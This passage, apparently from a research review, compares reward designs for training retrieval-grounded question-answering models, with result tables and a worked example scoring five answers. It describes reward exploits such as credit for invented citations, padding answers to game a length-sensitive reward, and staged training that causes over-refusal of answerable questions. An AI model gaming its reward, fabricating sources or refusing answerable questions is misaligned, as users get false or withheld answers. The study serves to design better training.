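| Model and training | Questions answered | Refusal score | Citation score | Required facts stated on answerable questions |
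|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, joint | 85% | 41.7 | 52.4 | 66% |
| Qwen3-4B, staged | 69% | 52.9 | 52.3 | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, joint | 81% | 45.6 | 49.0 | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, staged | 53% | 60.9 | 57.1 | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, joint | 98% | 27.0 | 33.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, staged | 45% | 63.8 | 39.4 | 46% |

Staged training taught the models to refuse, but it reduced factual recall by 12 to 19 percentage points. This loss isn't visible in the published correctness score, which also rises when a model attempts fewer unanswerable questions. The score went up for both 8-billion-parameter models even though their recall fell.

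The Llama results suggest that over-refusal caused the loss. The model's scores imply that staged training raised its refusal rate from about 3% to 65% on unanswerable questions, but also from about 1% to 32% on answerable ones. After either kind of training, the model stated about two-thirds of the required facts on the answerable questions it attempted.

The staged models also had extra training on 300 questions, so the comparison doesn't establish that the order of the lessons caused the difference. Staging also failed for the version of Llama without written reasoning, which still answered every question after staged training.

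### A small citation penalty that changed refusals

When Sim and colleagues trained models without the half-point deduction for bad citations, the answer rate rose to nearly 100% on all three datasets. On QAMPARI, where only 29.5% of questions are answerable, Qwen3-8B answered 52.5% of questions when trained with the deduction. Without it, the model's refusal score fell from 67.96 to 22.78, the score for never refusing.

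The deduction applies only to correct statements on answerable questions, so its effect on refusals must have been indirect. It may have made answering less rewarding during training, and so made the model more willing to refuse in general. Removing the deduction also improved the score for correct answers, so it seems to have reduced recall.

Qwen3-4B changed much less, which the researchers attribute to its smaller size. But it answered at least 98% of questions even with the deduction in place, so removing the deduction could not have reduced its refusals by much. The experiment concerned unsupported citations, not fabricated ones, and compared only two weights, 0 and 0.5. It still shows that a mild deduction can have a large effect in a retrieval-grounded model.

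### Rewarding dependence on the documents

A model can give a correct answer from memory and attach a suitable passage afterwards. CTRL-RAG, the method that Tan and colleagues developed, instead rewards answers that become more likely when a supporting document is present. For an answer $y$ to question $q$ with documents $D$, the program computes

$$\mathcal{E}(y) = \log P(y \mid q, D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log P(y \mid q, D \setminus \{d\})$$

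$D^+$ is the set of documents that annotators marked as supporting the answer. The program removes each in turn and uses the one whose removal makes the answer least likely.

In the Forth Bridge example, suppose the model gives "1890" a probability of 0.9 with P1 in the prompt and 0.1 without it. The contrast is $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$. If the model has already memorized the date and gives it a probability of 0.85 without P1, the contrast is only 0.06. The answer is the same, but in the second case the document barely raised its probability.

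The reward is 0 if the contrast falls below a threshold, which removes small differences that may be noise. Above the threshold, the program divides the contrast by the square root of the answer's length. Without this step, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers until it reached the limit. Dividing by the full length instead stopped answers from growing at all and hindered learning.

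Because a model can depend on a document that is wrong, Tan and colleagues also set the contrast to 0 when the answer is wrong. They compared several rewards by training models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy when the models reasoned before answering. PRGB replaces facts in the documents with placeholders, so a model cannot answer from memory.

| Reward | 8B: average of seven tests | 8B: PRGB | 30B: average of seven tests | 30B: PRGB |
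|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 81.6% | 84.7% | 80.3% | 84.5% |
| Correct answer | 83.6% | 86.7% | 83.1% | 85.9% |
| Citing the right documents | 82.4% | 85.8% | 82.4% | 85.2% |
| Correct answer and citations | 83.9% | 86.6% | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| Contrast | 83.8% | 88.1% | 85.0% | 89.5% |
| Contrast × correct answer | 85.0% | 89.4% | 84.9% | 88.9% |

The combined reward was 0.7 to 1.1 points better on average than a reward for correct answers and citations, and 2.5 to 2.8 points better on PRGB. These gains are modest but came without a loss of accuracy. In one run, accuracy without documents stayed roughly constant during training while the benefit from having documents grew by 6%, so the benefit did not grow because the model lost existing knowledge.

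None of these tests counted fabricated citations. The citation reward used for comparison is also weak, because it checks only that the right markers appear and does not penalize extra or invented ones.

CTRL-RAG also has practical limits. It needs annotated supporting documents and extra model runs to calculate each contrast. If no document supports an answer, there is nothing to remove, so training with this method doesn't teach the model when to abstain. Tan and colleagues left out the KL anchor because it conflicted with the contrast reward, which is designed to move the model away from its starting probabilities.

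### The same five answers under each reward

The next table shows the reward each design gives to the five answers in the Forth Bridge example, with GRPO advantages in brackets. The staged column uses the second-stage reward and leaves out format points.

| Answer | Binary RAR | CaRR | Staged training | CTRL-RAG with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, cited | 1 (+0.50) | 1.0 (+1.55) | 1.5 (+1.84) | 1 |
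| B: correct, invented source (P7) | 1 (+0.50) | 0.7 (+0.84) | 0.5 (−0.20) | Between 0 and 1 |
| C: wrong, invented source (P7) | 0 (−2.00) | 0 (−0.80) | 0.5 (−0.20) | 0 |
| D: hedged, no citation | 1 (+0.50) | 0 (−0.80) | 0.5 (−0.20) | 0 |
| E: abstention | 1 (+0.50) | 0 (−0.80) | 0 (−1.22) | 0 |

Binary RAR clearly discourages the false date in C but gives the other four answers the same reward, assuming its judge does not flag P7. CaRR rewards A more than B but still reinforces B. Under CTRL-RAG, B's year may depend heavily on P1 even though B's citation does not. If A has the highest contrast, B has a positive advantage whenever its scaled reward is above 0.25.

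Only the staged reward gives B a negative advantage, using a deduction of half a point. It also gives E the lowest score, which is appropriate because P1 contains the date. But it scores C higher than an abstention, even though C is wrong and cites an invented source. If the retriever had failed to return P1, the same reward would give E about 1 point and the others 0.

An existence check that gave 0 to any answer citing a nonexistent document would fix CaRR's treatment of B. A would then have an advantage of +2.0 and the other four −0.5. A correct answer without a citation would earn 0.7, so adding an uncertain citation would be worthwhile only if the source were at least 70% likely to be real and supporting. This threshold is equivalent to $\lambda = 2.3$, although no reward is negative. Zhang, Lv and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would still give the model no reason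 to abstain when it does not know the answer.
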